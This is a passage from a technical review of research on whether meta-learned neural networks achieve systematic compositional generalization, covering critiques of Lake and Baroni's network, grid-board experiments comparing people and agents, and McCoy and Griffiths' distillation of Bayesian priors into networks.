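To check how new the test grammars were, Willkomm and colleagues compared the forms of the three operations in each grammar, ignoring the words and colours. For 178 of the 200 validation grammars, some training grammar has the same three forms. Another 21 combine forms from training in a new way, and only one contains a form absent from training. Lake and Baroni had excluded exact copies of training grammars, but a grammar with the same operations and different words or colours still counted as new. So the test mostly measures whether the network can attach new words to familiar operations.

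The queries are also simple. In training, 69.3% have two to four words and 76.5% apply at most one operation, and the validation queries are very similar. Accuracy varies widely between types of phrase. It is above 99% when the outermost operation takes a single colour word, but 74.0% when it takes whole phrases on both sides.

Woydt and colleagues had already looked at individual episodes. They drew ten answers to each validation query from one of the released networks, and in the worst episode only 41% were correct. In that episode, "gazzer" triples whatever comes before it and "fep" doubles it. The support examples show tripling several times but doubling only once, in a phrase that also contains "gazzer" and produces six circles. A careful learner could divide six by three to work out that "fep" doubles, but the network often tripled instead.

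This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the released network appears to be the one that Lake and Baroni trained to make human-like mistakes. When Willkomm and colleagues repeated the exercise, randomly sampling answers lowered that network's overall accuracy from 95.7% to 83.8%, but lowered the accuracy of the version trained only on correct answers from 95.2% to 92.6%. But the episode with "fep" and "gazzer" was among the three worst for every network they tested, so training on mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

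### Longer phrases

As queries grow from two words to eight, the network's accuracy falls from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the recurrent network's falls from 98.5% to 10.5%. All of these queries are within the range of lengths used in training, where the longest input is eight words. The network still reproduces at least 99% of the support examples.

To check whether accuracy fell on longer phrases only because they came from harder grammars, Willkomm and colleagues kept 293 grammars and their support examples fixed and varied only the query length. Accuracy still fell, from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight. Another control removed the operations, so the network only had to write down the colours of the words in order. On eight-word phrases, it got 98.8% right when all the words were the same but 64.0% when the phrase mixed several colours.

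Accuracy also depended on how the operation word divided the phrase. Among seven-word queries with a swapping operation like "kiki", accuracy was 74–78% when one side of the operation word had a single word and 36–51% when both sides had more than one, although the rule is the same in both cases.

The network's accuracy drops to 16.3% on nine-word queries and below 1% on queries of ten or more words, even though the correct answers have no more than eight circles. The network also almost never writes an answer longer than eight circles. When the researchers gave it the first eight circles of a longer answer, it ended the answer there with a probability of at least 0.98.

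Extra examples can also make the network less accurate, though a person unsure about a rule would welcome them. When the transformer trained with 14 support examples per episode receives 40, it gets only 2% of new queries right and can reproduce only 4% of the examples. This is probably because it reads all the examples as one string, which becomes far longer than any string in training. The recurrent network, which stores examples in a separate memory, stays at 80–83%.

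The collapse beyond eight words is the limit Lake and Baroni had already found with SCAN's length split. That limit doesn't explain the decline from two to eight words, because all of those queries are within the range the network was trained on. But this decline isn't clearly unlike human behaviour, since Lake and Baroni's volunteers also did worse on longer answers.

### Rules of an unfamiliar form

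In all of Lake and Baroni's training languages, every operation has one or two arguments and uses all of them, its word follows the first argument, and its result has at least two parts. Willkomm and colleagues broke these regularities one at a time. They used single colour words as arguments, so that one support example was enough to show what the rule does. The table gives the percentage of support examples the transformer reproduced and the percentage of new phrases it answered correctly.

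| Operation in the support examples | Examples reproduced | New phrases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation between two words | 100 | 95 |
| Control: seven-part result in a new pairing | 100 | 95 |
| Operation word before its one argument | 91 | 45 |
| Operation word before its two arguments | 69 | 13 |
| Three arguments | 100 | 34 |
| Doubles the word on its left, ignores the word on its right | 100 | 31 |
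| Leaves its word unchanged | 38 | 6 |

When the network cannot reproduce even the support examples, the test reveals little about whether it can transfer a rule. The clearest failures are on the operation with three arguments and the one that ignores a word, because the network copies every example correctly but misapplies the rule to new words. The deliberate mistakes in training seem to matter for the operation that ignores a word. The released network that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers got 66% on it, about twice the figure in the table.

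The wrong answers often follow the conventions of the training languages. Given an operation that leaves its word unchanged, the transformers usually wrote the colour twice, because no operation in training produces a single circle. Colour words led to the opposite error, because in training they always stand for one circle. In one test "dax" meant blue followed by yellow, and the examples showed it only inside longer phrases. Asked about "dax" alone, the network always answered with one circle, even in the 328 of 1,000 episodes in which it reproduced all fourteen support examples.

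The network might fail on these rules because they are new in some respect, or because they were demonstrated too few times. The control in the second row of the table tests these explanations. An operation with two arguments can arrange them in a seven-part result, such as $u_1u_1u_1u_1u_2u_1u_1$. The researchers found 19 such arrangements that training had never combined with an operation on two single words, although each had occurred with operations that accept longer phrases. They demonstrated these new pairings as often as the altered rules. The network got 95% right, compared with 96% for seven-part results that training had combined with operations on two single words. Altering a single property, with equally frequent demonstrations, reduced accuracy to between 1% and 45%.

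Willkomm and colleagues infer that the network fills practised patterns with new items instead of working out what a rule does. Lack of evidence cannot explain the failures, since the same number of examples is enough when the pattern is familiar. However, they acknowledge a weakness in their control. Answers have at most eight circles, so a seven-part result leaves almost no room for arguments longer than one word. An operation that accepts phrases therefore produces the same examples as one that accepts only single words. The network had already practised on examples that look just like the control's, even though the pairings are new in the hidden grammar.

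However, Lake and Baroni's best networks had almost always succeeded with 26 operations whose eight-part results were absent from training. They could not have done this by only reusing whole patterns from training. They must be able to infer an unfamiliar arrangement of the arguments from the examples, at least when the arrangement has a familiar number of parts.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network was rigid about the number of parts in a rule's result. They replaced "wif", which repeats a colour three times, with versions that repeat it different numbers of times. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, less reliably as the number grew, but not once or nine times. In those two cases it even failed to copy answers that were in its input. When they retrained the network without any rule whose result has four parts, it could not reliably learn to repeat a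 colour four times, although its training included rules whose results have three and five parts. A person who understood "three times" and "five times" would surely have no trouble with four. So the network can generalize over the order of the arguments but much less over their number.

### Two rules that work separately

The most damaging test uses only ordinary rules. Willkomm and colleagues gave the network a language with two operations between phrases. The operation f reverses its two sides, as "kiki" did, and g keeps them in order:

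$$x_1\ \text{f}\ x_2 \to x_2\,x_1 \qquad x_1\ \text{g}\ x_2 \to x_1\,x_2$$

When a phrase contains both f and g, the order of their rules in the grammar decides which one splits it first. If the rule for f comes first, the phrase splits at every f, from last to first, before it splits at any g. The learner never sees the list of rules, but examples with one f and one g show the order. If the words a, b and c mean the colours A, B and C, then "a f b g c" gives BCA when f comes first and BAC when g does.

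In a language where f comes first, the last f in "a f b g c f d" splits the phrase into "a f b g c" and "d", so the output is D followed by the output of "a f b g c". In that shorter phrase, f again splits first, into "a" and "b g c", which gives the output of "b g c" followed by A. Since g keeps the order, "b g c" gives BC. The shorter phrase therefore gives BCA, and the whole phrase gives DBCA.

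The researchers tested the network on this query as a whole, on its inner part alone, and on its outer step with the inner part already worked out. For comparison, they also tested a phrase of the same length in which all three operations are f.

| Query | Correct answer | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inner part: a f b g c | BCA | 100% |
| Outer step: b c a f d | DBCA | 98.8% |
| Whole: a f b g c f d | DBCA | 0% |
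| Comparison: a f b f c f d | DCBA | 100% |

The zero result comes from 5,000 queries across 500 grammars. In the mirror-image case, where g comes first and the phrase has the form "a g b f c g d", the network answered both parts correctly every time but the whole phrase 2.6% of the time.

In 80.5% of cases the network wrote DCBA, the correct answer to the comparison phrase, treating the g as another f. Length does not explain the error, since the network always solved the comparison phrase, which has just as many words and operations. The support examples also gave enough information to find the correct answer. They included both kinds of mixed phrase, the network reproduced all of them, and the researchers checked that every grammar that the generator could produce and that fits the examples gives the same answer.

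The released network trained only on correct answers also scored 0% on the whole phrase, but its errors were more sensible. In 54% of cases it answered BADC, which would be right if g came first, and in another 36% its answer matched some other way of grouping the phrase. Most of its mistakes were like working out 2 + 3 × 4 as 20, with the operations combined in the wrong order. Yet it had answered every phrase with one f and one g correctly, and those depend on the same order.

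Lake and Baroni's stated limits do not cover this result, because the episode, the phrase length and the form of each rule are all within the training range. The result is also a failure of systematicity in the sense they claimed to have achieved. Willkomm and colleagues point out that nothing in the design makes a network's answers consistent with one another, since it answers each query separately, without access to its other answers.

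Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network was inconsistent even on the language that Lake and Baroni had used with their volunteers. They kept the fourteen support examples, generated 100 new query phrases at random, and tested the network trained only on correct answers, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours and operations. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On the other 24, it was right under some assignments and wrong under others, although the assignment should make no difference.

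The network often failed on "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", whose correct answer is GGGYGY. It was right in 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a second way of grouping the phrase also counts. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this with its success on "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which they regard as almost the same phrase. But the answer to that phrase is six green circles, so the network only has to get the number right, and the comparison makes the failure look more arbitrary than it is. The network's sensitivity to colour is harder to justify. Accuracy was 62% when the word missing from the longer examples meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

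In private correspondence, Lake suggested that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the support examples, in case the network had a problem with one particular order. This is the only direct response from either original author that they report. Accuracy on the troublesome phrase rose from 46% to 64%. When the missing colour was yellow, it rose to 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept the improvement but count it as another sign of fragility, since the order of the examples carries no information about the rules.

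### What would count as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even a network with perfect behaviour would not meet the original challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic. In a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a speaker could memorise all four as a list and behave perfectly. But the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four sentences rather than only three. Analysing the sentences into two names and a relation does explain it.

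A symbolic system can also have gaps, but Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that these require an extra stipulation, so a symbolic system is systematic by default. The rival explanation from meta-learning, that training penalised every network with gaps, would account for systematic behaviour if networks behaved systematically. But the phrase "a f b g c f d" shows that a network can still have gaps after such training.

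Woydt and colleagues are more interested in the kind of mistake the network makes. Someone who consistently applies a misunderstood rule is still reasoning systematically, and a teacher can correct that error much more easily than errors that come and go. Woydt and colleagues attribute the network's mistakes to its design, which makes it answer in one pass without testing a guess against the support examples. In the episode with "fep" and "gazzer", such a check would have exposed the confusion, because tripling twice gives nine circles and the example shows six. They conclude that a successful system needs symbolic representations of its rules and the ability to check and revise them, and they see recent language models trained to reason in steps as progress in this direction. Their argument for checking is stronger than their argument for symbols, since a network that writes out its reasoning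 can check a guess without a separate symbolic component.

Lake and Baroni could point to the word "human-like" in their paper's title. They never claimed that people follow rules perfectly, and their volunteers were wrong about a fifth of the time. Whether the new failures count against the network as a model of people therefore depends on how people do on the same tests. Willkomm and colleagues note that human performance on the changed rules and the composition test is unknown, and say their results do not refute meta-learning as a model of human learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and think that anyone who proposes the network as a model of people should have to run the experiment. They also object that a person can understand a rule and still make mistakes, whereas the version of the network they tested had learned only from correct answers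 and so had no human mistakes to imitate.

*Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) examines a related task in which people combine visual functions whose order matters. A transformer trained with Lake and Baroni's method came close to human accuracy, and after further training on data modelled on human behaviour it also captured finer patterns in people's errors. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar match with human generalization in another related task. These studies support the claim that a meta-trained network can imitate people on the kind of problem it was trained on, but they do not test a network on rules of a form that its training left out.

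### The same training on coloured grids

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, applied Lake and Baroni's method to pictures instead of words. Their problems resemble the ARC puzzles but are much more uniform. Each ten-by-ten grid contains one or two coloured objects, one of which changes. The possible changes are moving by one cell, turning by 90 degrees, mirroring, growing into neighbouring cells and changing colour.

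Three properties of an object decide what happens to it: its shape, its colour, and the presence of a particular second object in the grid. In one episode, objects of a certain shape turn clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects accompanied by the second object grow leftwards. Another episode has different rules. The twelve support examples include two for each property alone and two for each pair of properties. The query object has all three properties, so the correct answer combines all three changes.

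The researchers trained a transformer with 5.7 million weights on 82,908 such episodes and tested it on 8,546 others. The test episodes combined types of change that had never occurred together in a training query. For example, if training queries combined moving, turning and mirroring, a test query might combine moving, turning and growing. As in Lake and Baroni's work, the network also had to reproduce its support examples during training.

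The table shows the percentage of grids that the network and the language models got right in every cell. In the easier version of the task, the support set has three examples that show the full three-part change.

| Model | Three examples of the full change | Twelve examples of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 64.04 | 0.53 |
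| 8-billion-weight model for ARC puzzles | 95.71 | 0.70 |
| The same model with test-time training | | 78.20 |
| Small meta-trained network | 99.92 | 78.26 |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. They also had no practice on this format, while the small network had trained only on it. The ARC model, from the team that took first place in the 2024 ARC Prize, failed almost completely until it could update its weights on the support examples of the test episodes. It then did as well as the meta-trained network. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that those examples taught the model how to combine changes, so a large model may need only a little practice of the right kind.

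The score of 78.26% comes from one division of the data. Over four divisions, the meta-trained network averaged 86.73%. The researchers then removed parts of the design to see how each affected accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.05% without the copying task, 75.27% without the examples of single changes, and 21.01% without the examples of paired changes. The last figure had a standard deviation of 19 points across the four divisions.

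Mondorf and colleagues attribute the last drop to the difficulty of going from single changes to three at once without an intermediate step. Willkomm and colleagues see it as further evidence that these networks depend on compositions they have practised, and a network that had abstracted the three rules should indeed be able to combine them without seeing the pairs. Some of the drop may also come from missing information. Turning a shape and then mirroring it gives a different result from mirroring it and then turning it, so if the order varies between episodes, the network can learn it only from the paired examples.

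In the full design, the network combined three changes that it had never combined before, which is close to what the language network failed to do with "a f b g c f d". The training queries may explain the difference. Every query in the grid episodes required three changes, so the network constantly practised going from pairs to triples, whereas fewer than a quarter of the queries in the invented languages applied more than one operation. When the researchers allowed more directions and colours in the grid task, accuracy was still 88.10%. They tested only five types of change on grids of one size, and they do not know how the method would do with more complex ones.

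### Incentives and practice

Lake accepts that practice is important and has made it the centre of a research programme. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that researchers have underestimated neural networks by training them for one thing and testing them on another. They call this the Problem of Incentive and Practice. On this view, when networks trained in the ordinary way fail tests such as SCAN, their failures are weak evidence about what a network could learn.

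Irie and Lake's clearest example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Ordinary training measures performance only on the current task, so it does not penalize forgetting the previous one. Researchers have tried to protect old weights with hand-designed penalties, with limited success. The alternative is to train the network on episodes that require remembering, in which it reads examples of one task, then of another, and must answer queries about both. Irie and co-workers did this with a network that had to learn what to keep because its memory has a fixed size. It succeeded on a standard image test where hand-designed methods had failed. Irie and Lake extend the argument to learning from few examples and to reasoning in several steps. They suggest that the same principle explains some of the abilities of large language models, because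 ordinary text often introduces a new idea and then uses it again.

Irie and Lake acknowledge that someone must express the desired skill as examples, queries and answers, and design a process that generates the episodes. The most important limit is that a network trained on one kind of composition will probably not transfer the skill to a very different kind. They describe this as an open challenge that may require training larger models on more varied problems. They also know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience that children have.

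Willkomm and colleagues argue that more varied training does not answer the objection. The network had practised both f and g but failed on their combination. In their view, adding that combination to the training would teach the network one more pattern, but not how to derive the next one. They propose to settle the question by training the network on a much wider range of grammars, then repeating the composition test to see whether the failure disappears or only moves to longer or stranger phrases.

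## Grid patterns with and without a hidden grammar

The critics of Lake and Baroni's network had no human results on their changed tests, but an earlier line of work included human results. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) gave people and meta-trained networks the same simple game on two sets of boards. A short grammar generated one set, while the other had similar surface statistics but no grammar. Players who use the grammar should do worse on the second set, while those who rely on the statistics should do about equally well on both.

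### Finding the red tiles

The board is a seven-by-seven grid of tiles, all covered at the start except one red tile. Clicking a tile shows whether it is red or blue. The aim is to uncover all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible, and the game ends when the last red tile is uncovered. Each board is one episode, with no separate support set because the tiles uncovered so far serve as the examples.

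The grammar starts from the first red tile and grows a chain, a tree or a loop. A chain is a straight line that grows by one tile at each end. A tree adds two tiles at right angles to each other, then grows again from one of them, and never fills a two-by-two square. A loop starts as a red two-by-two square and grows by adding more such squares. After each step the shape stops growing with probability one half, and it always stops at the edge of the board. A horizontal chain that starts in the middle column therefore has three tiles half of the time, five a quarter of the time and seven a quarter of the time.

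Knowing these rules helps a great deal. For example, if a player knows that the shape is a chain and has found red tiles on both sides of the first one, any remaining red tiles must be at the two ends. If the game has not ended, more red tiles remain, and the player can finish without uncovering another blue tile.

### Keeping the statistics without the grammar

Kumar and colleagues made the control boards with a second network, which plays no part in the game itself.

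1. They took the boards that the grammar can produce, hid one tile at a time, and trained the network to fill in the missing tile. It reached about 99% accuracy.
2. They coloured a new board at random, with an even chance of red or blue for each tile.
3. They hid one tile, used the network to compute the probability that it was red given the other 48, and recoloured it at random with that probability.
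4. They did the same for every tile in a random order. After 20 such rounds, or 980 recolourings, they kept the result as one control board.

This is a standard procedure called Gibbs sampling. The researchers then compared the two sets on three statistics: the number of red tiles minus the number of blue tiles, the number of neighbouring pairs that match in colour minus the number that don't, and the same count for groups of three. The two sets did not differ significantly on any of them.

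Two boards can have the same number of red tiles and the same number of matching neighbours even though only one follows the rule. For example, if a board has a line of five red tiles away from the edge, 72 of its 84 neighbouring pairs match in colour whether the line is straight or crooked, but only the straight line is a chain.

The control boards also partly reflect the network that generated them, which matters for interpreting the results. A network with exactly correct probabilities could never have turned a grammar board into one that breaks the grammar, because it would have given the necessary recolouring a probability of zero. The boards that break the grammar come from the network's errors and from its predictions about half-random boards unlike any in its training.

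### Opposite preferences

Fifty people played 24 boards each without any practice. Half of the people played grammar boards and half played controls. The agents that played the game were recurrent networks with 120 memory units. They learned by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for actions instead of correct answers. An agent gained a point for each red tile and ten for the last one, and lost a point for each blue tile. Kumar and colleagues trained separate agents on the two sets of boards, for a million episodes each, and tested them on new boards from the same set.

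People did better on the grammar boards than on the controls, uncovering fewer blue tiles, and agents did better on the controls (p < 0.0001 in both cases). People also did better on the control boards that happened to obey the grammar than on the other controls, while agents did about equally well on both.

The order of the clicks supports the same conclusion. On grammar boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game than in the first, while the agents' rate fell. The rise is what one would expect if people first work out the shape and then follow it. On the control boards, the agents improved during a game and people did not.

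This first agent played poorly, however. It did worse than a simple procedure that clicks at random next to a red tile, and people beat it on both kinds of board. Kumar and colleagues therefore replaced its first layer with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filter across the whole board and so makes it easier to learn patterns among neighbouring tiles. The new agent beat the simple procedure and also beat people on the control boards, but people still beat it on the grammar boards. This is much stronger evidence than the first result, because the agent's loss on the grammar boards can't be explained by it being bad at the game in general.

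### Eight rules and four networks

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 800 people and eight rules, each with its own controls. The rules were the tree rule from the earlier experiment, copy (a random three-by-three pattern appears twice), symmetry, rectangle, connected (a closed loop), pyramid, cross and zigzag. The controls again matched the originals on the three simple statistics, except in two cases involving pyramids and symmetric boards. The researchers scored each player relative to the procedure that clicks next to red tiles, to allow for differences in difficulty between boards.

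Across all eight rules, people did better on the rule boards than on the controls by about one standard deviation (t = 13.8, with 400 people in each group). The recurrent agents, which now had a convolutional layer and two million training episodes, did better on the controls than on the rule boards by about 0.6 standard deviations (t = 4.9). People beat the agents on the rule boards by about 1.4 standard deviations, but the overall difference between people and agents on the controls was not significant (p = 0.341).

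The researchers also trained three other kinds of network for eight million episodes each: Episodic Planning Networks, which add a memory of recent moves to the recurrent agent; a small transformer; and CoRelNet, which uses a table of similarities between all 49 tiles. All three did better on the controls overall, but the pattern is less consistent in the tests for each rule, which are reported in the preprint by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022).

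| Player | Better on rule boards | Better on controls | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | all the other rules | | symmetry |
| Recurrent network | rectangle, cross | copy, symmetry, connected, pyramid | tree, zigzag |
| Episodic Planning Network | connected, pyramid | all the other rules | |
| Transformer | connected, tree | all the other rules | |
| CoRelNet | symmetry, connected | all the other rules | |

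Copy is the only rule for which all four networks did better on the controls than on the boards that follow the rule. Only CoRelNet, which receives the similarities between tiles directly, did better on symmetric boards than on their controls. The recurrent network generally scored higher than the other three, so the transformer's result is weak evidence of what a large transformer could learn.

On rule boards, the tests in the preprint show a significant human advantage over the agents for only five of the eight rules, although the paper's count is seven, all except cross. They show no clear difference on symmetry and cross, and a clear advantage for the recurrent agents on trees (t = 9.1). The tree is the only rule taken from the 2020 grammar. In 2020 the agent had to find out whether it was facing a tree, a chain or a loop, whereas in 2023 it trained on trees alone. Perhaps the original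 difficulty lay partly in recognising which rule applied.

In the tests described so far, each agent had trained on the kind of board it was tested on. Kumar and colleagues also trained agents only on rule boards and then tested them on controls. For the rules with the largest gaps between people and agents, these agents did about as well on the controls as on new rule boards, or better. For seven of the eight rules, an agent trained on a mixture of all of them did at least as well on the controls as on rule boards. This is surprising because networks usually do worse on problems outside their training distribution. The result suggests the agents had learned features that the controls share with the rule boards.

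Individual clicks by people and the agent fit this interpretation. On a half-finished symmetric board, the agent tended to choose a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most of the ten people who saw the board chose one guaranteed to be red. On a copy board, half of the people clicked a tile that had to be red under the rule, but the agent clicked nowhere near the second copy.

### A bias that comes before training

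Kumar and colleagues explain these results with what they call a meta-inductive bias. Meta-learning gives a network an inductive bias for new tasks, but it is itself a kind of learning. Many strategies can earn a good reward on the same task distribution, and the network's architecture and training method influence which one it finds. A network trained on tasks generated from a grammar therefore won't necessarily learn that grammar.

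This is consistent with the argument that meta-learning approaches Bayesian inference, because that argument concerns the best possible network, which training may not find. An ideal predictor trained on grammar boards would assign a probability of 1 to the two ends of an unfinished chain, so it would click exactly like someone who knew the rule. "Statistics" in these papers therefore has to mean approximate statistics, and the agents go wrong because they learned an approximation that only roughly follows the rule. Their behaviour can't show whether a network with the exact probabilities would contain a rule.

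The controls are the weakest part of the argument. A neural network produced them, and its errors determined how they differ from the originals, so they may contain regularities that other networks learn easily. The 2023 paper acknowledges this. The experiments show that different boards are easy for people and for these networks, as one would expect if their biases differ, but they are weaker evidence that the difference is between rules and statistics.

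Kumar and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks can meta-learn abstract rules. In 2020 they suggested trying graph networks, neuro-symbolic methods and attention (the core mechanism of transformers), which all break the input into parts. They also thought a plain network might succeed with a rich enough training environment, though this could take an impractical amount of data. The transformer in their later study still did better on the controls, despite having attention. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) reports a more encouraging result, in which a network reached human performance on a test with geometric shapes when given suitable training and a built-in constraint that favours learning relations.

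### Training on descriptions and programs

If the architecture does not favour abstract rules, an extra training target might make the network favour them. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tested this on smaller, four-by-four boards whose patterns came from people instead of a grammar. Each of 272 participants saw boards with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. This is Gibbs sampling again, with people in place of the network, and the boards move towards patterns that people find simple. The researchers used the 500 most frequent boards and, as before, made controls from them with a network.

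A recurrent agent trained only on the human boards did better on the controls than on new human boards, and people did the opposite (p < 0.0001 for both). The researchers then gave new agents a second job during training. Besides playing the game, they had to predict a list of numbers that represented a description of the hidden board:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{game}} + c \cdot \text{MSE}(\hat{\psi}, \psi)$$

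Here $\psi$ is the list of numbers, $\hat{\psi}$ is the agent's prediction, MSE is the mean squared error between them, and $c$ is the weight of the second job. The agent never receives the description itself, and in the test it receives only the board.

Some descriptions were sentences people wrote so that someone else could reproduce the board. Others were synthetic sentences that listed the row and column of every red tile. A language model turned both kinds into numbers. The remaining descriptions were programs that draw the board by moving a pen. DreamCoder, a system that searches for programs, wrote them using either a few basic commands or a library. It expands the library by adding reusable pieces of earlier programs as new commands. The numbers for programs came from the internal state of the network that guides DreamCoder's search. The table shows each agent's results, with 15 training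 runs per condition.

| Extra target | Human boards compared with controls |
|---|---|
| None | better on controls (p < 0.0001) |
| The board itself, tile by tile | no significant difference (p = 0.252) |
| Synthetic sentences | better on controls (p = 0.0016) |
| People's sentences | better on human boards (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs without a library | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with a library | better on human boards (p < 0.0001) |

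The agent trained with people's sentences scored best on the human boards. On the control boards it did worse than the agent without an extra target (p = 0.021), so the sentences had not simply made it a better player. Training an agent to predict the board tile by tile also helped on the human boards, but it did not produce the human pattern.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to compression. A person can write "U shape" where the synthetic sentence lists every tile, and DreamCoder's library can contain a command that draws the same U. People's sentences were shorter on average than the synthetic ones, and programs with a library were shorter than programs without one. Boards that people described briefly tended to have short library programs. This correlation was significantly stronger than the one between the lengths of people's sentences and programs without a library (p =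 0.0034), which suggests that the library contained some of the concepts that people use.

The paper supports a link between compression and human-like play, but it doesn't show that compression alone is responsible. The evidence for the library is largely that one agent had a significant preference for human boards and the other had a non-significant one, which is weaker than a direct comparison between the two agents. The library's commands are also both short and useful as concepts, and no condition used descriptions that were equally short but followed no human concept. In another control, the extra target came from a network trained to fill in hidden tiles, and the agent improved on both kinds of board. This suggests that predicting just any network's internal state is not enough to produce the preference for human boards.

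The sentences gave the agent new information from people, but DreamCoder worked from the same human-made boards the agent trained on, plus a small drawing language that the researchers had written. Much of what the agent needed was therefore already in its training boards, but it did not learn this from playing alone. The drawback of using programs is that someone must design a suitable language for each new domain. The paper describes this as an important limitation, along with the expense of collecting human descriptions for larger environments.

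### Larger models on similar grids

All of these agents are tiny by current standards. Larger models have been tested on similar grids, but in different tasks. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024), Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues had people and GPT-4 pass seven-by-seven patterns along a chain, as in the game of telephone. In some chains each player reproduced the board directly, and in others every second player saw only a written description. GPT-4's boards ended up more complex than people's. Passing the boards through language made them simpler, and the effect was larger for people. The researchers infer that GPT-4 already relies on language-like representations when it processes an image. GPT-4 only had to transcribe an image, though, so some of the extra complexity may come from misread tiles.

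*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and newer models, including OpenAI's o3, gave for grid puzzles. People stated the intended concept considerably more often, and their rules mentioned objects more often and cells, rows and columns less often. When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%, so scoring the grids alone would have underestimated how often it had found the rule.

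## Moving a symbolic prior over languages into a network

The agents that Kumar and colleagues trained on rule-based boards did not learn the rules from play alone, and needed an extra training target such as people's sentences or short programs. A symbolic model can also generate the training tasks, so that a network trained on them learns the model's preferences among rules. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) applies this method, called inductive bias distillation, to languages made of letters. Because McCoy and Griffiths wrote the prior themselves, critics could later ask how much of it the network had learned.

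### From a grammar of languages to starting weights

A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Linguists use formal languages as simplified models of patterns in natural languages. The repeated AB pattern resembles "under the vase on the table in the library", where A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase.

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, had built a symbolic Bayesian learner for such languages. Its hypotheses are small programs made from operations such as attaching a character to a string, flipping a weighted coin, or having a program call itself. Shorter programs have higher prior probability. The learner did well on a wide range of languages, often from very few strings, but its search through programs is far too slow for a large body of English text.

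To give a network a similar bias, McCoy and Griffiths first defined a probability distribution over languages. The languages are built from letters by joining strings, choosing between two strings, and applying an operation called `plus`, which keeps inserting new copies of a string with a set probability. `plus(AB, 0, 0.5)` inserts each copy at the start, which gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB, and so on. `plus(AB, 1, 0.5)` inserts each copy between the A and the B, which gives AB, AABB, AAABBB, and so on. Another operation, synchrony, makes two parts of a string correspond, as in ACCDACCD. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable.

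They could not reuse Yang and Piantadosi's operations unchanged, because 94.4% of 10,000 languages sampled from the resulting prior contained only one string. A Bayesian search can still work with such a prior, because the data shift the search towards longer programs. A network learns only from the languages it is trained on, so training on samples from this prior would have taught it very little.

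In the second step, they sampled 25,000 languages for training and 500 more to choose the best version of the network. They kept the 56 languages in Yang and Piantadosi's test out of both sets.

The third step was to meta-learn the network's starting weights with MAML. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a more durable memory, trained to predict each next letter and the end of the string. For each language, the inner loop trained on between 10 and 200 strings, and the outer loop used the errors on 1,000 others to adjust the starting weights. To learn a new language, the network then starts from the meta-learned weights and learns from a few strings with ordinary training. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only as a tool and do not claim that people acquire their biases in this way.

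### Three learners and three strings

Suppose the examples are AB, AABB and AAABBB. The table gives three rules that fit them and the probability of the examples under each. In the first two rules, each repetition has a 50% chance of being the last.

| Rule | Probability of the three strings |
|---|---|
| Some number of As, then equally many Bs | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 |
| Any number of As, then any number of Bs | 1/4 × 1/16 × 1/64 = 1/4,096 |
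| One of exactly these three strings | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 |

The list fits best, but it has to spell out twelve letters, while the equal-numbers rule needs two. If every extra letter halved the prior probability, the list would start out 1,024 times less probable than the rule and, despite its better fit, end up over 400 times less probable. The equal-numbers rule also beats the unequal rule, which is about as short but makes the three strings 64 times less likely. A Bayesian learner therefore settles on equal numbers. Yang and Piantadosi's learner did so with a program that works for any length: it writes an A and a B, then flips a coin to decide whether to call itself and put the result between them.

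A plain network starts from random weights, which do not favour counting. With so few strings, it will probably learn something closer to which letters follow which. In the three examples, half of the As come before another A and half before a B, while half of the Bs come before another B and half end the string. A learner that tracked only these facts would learn the unequal rule, and only one in three of the strings it produced would have as many As as Bs.

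The meta-trained network does much better than this but does not match the program. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) took one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had released and trained it on strings of this language and of a harder one with equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs. They then checked for every $n$ up to 1,000 whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right place. The table also gives the F-score, which McCoy and Griffiths had used. It is 1 if the network's 25 most probable strings all belong to the language and the network can produce the language's 25 most frequent strings.

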